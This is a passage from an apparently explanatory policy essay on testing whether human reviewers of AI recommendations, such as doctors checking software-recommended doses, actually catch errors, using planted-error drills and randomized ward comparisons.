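A regulator could begin by asking what the reviewer knows that the system doesn't, and how long each review takes. If staff have 40 seconds per case and the relevant file takes five minutes to read, training won't make the review effective. Tech Policy Press's *AI efficiency can undermine accountability even with humans in the loop* argues that productivity targets and time pressure turn careful review into routine acceptance. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people doing a simple task were less likely to correct an AI's mistake if correcting it took extra work.

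The organisation could also test its reviewers with planted errors. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) proposes such exercises to find out whether staff rely on AI too much. Suppose a hospital claims that its doctors catch 80% of unsafe recommendations, and a regulator suspects that the real figure is 60%. About 29 planted errors would be enough to test the claim, by the formula used earlier for death rates. If only 1% of the software's recommendations were unsafe, the hospital would need about 2,900 ordinary cases to see that many.

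The hospital would need to intercept the planted doses before they reached a patient. It would also need to include correct recommendations in the test, because otherwise a doctor who rejected everything would get a perfect score. It should tell staff that drills happen but not when, which would also lead them to expect to explain their decisions.

A drill can test only for known errors. A hospital can plant a tenfold overdose, a missing blood result or a recommendation for the wrong patient, but not a subtly wrong sepsis dose, because no one knows the right one. Passing the drill would show that doctors catch gross errors and faulty inputs, but the regulator should not treat it as evidence that they can improve on the software's ordinary recommendations.

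To find out whether a doctor's review of the software's recommended doses protects patients, the hospital has to compare groups of patients. It could randomly assign some wards to use the software with review and others to work without the software. Where the law and the ethics committee allow it, a third group could receive the software's recommended dose without review, unless the dose breaches fixed safety limits. If patients do equally well with and without the doctor's review, the hospital may still want a doctor at the bedside to examine patients and talk to families, but it could no longer cite that doctor's signature as a safeguard against wrong doses.
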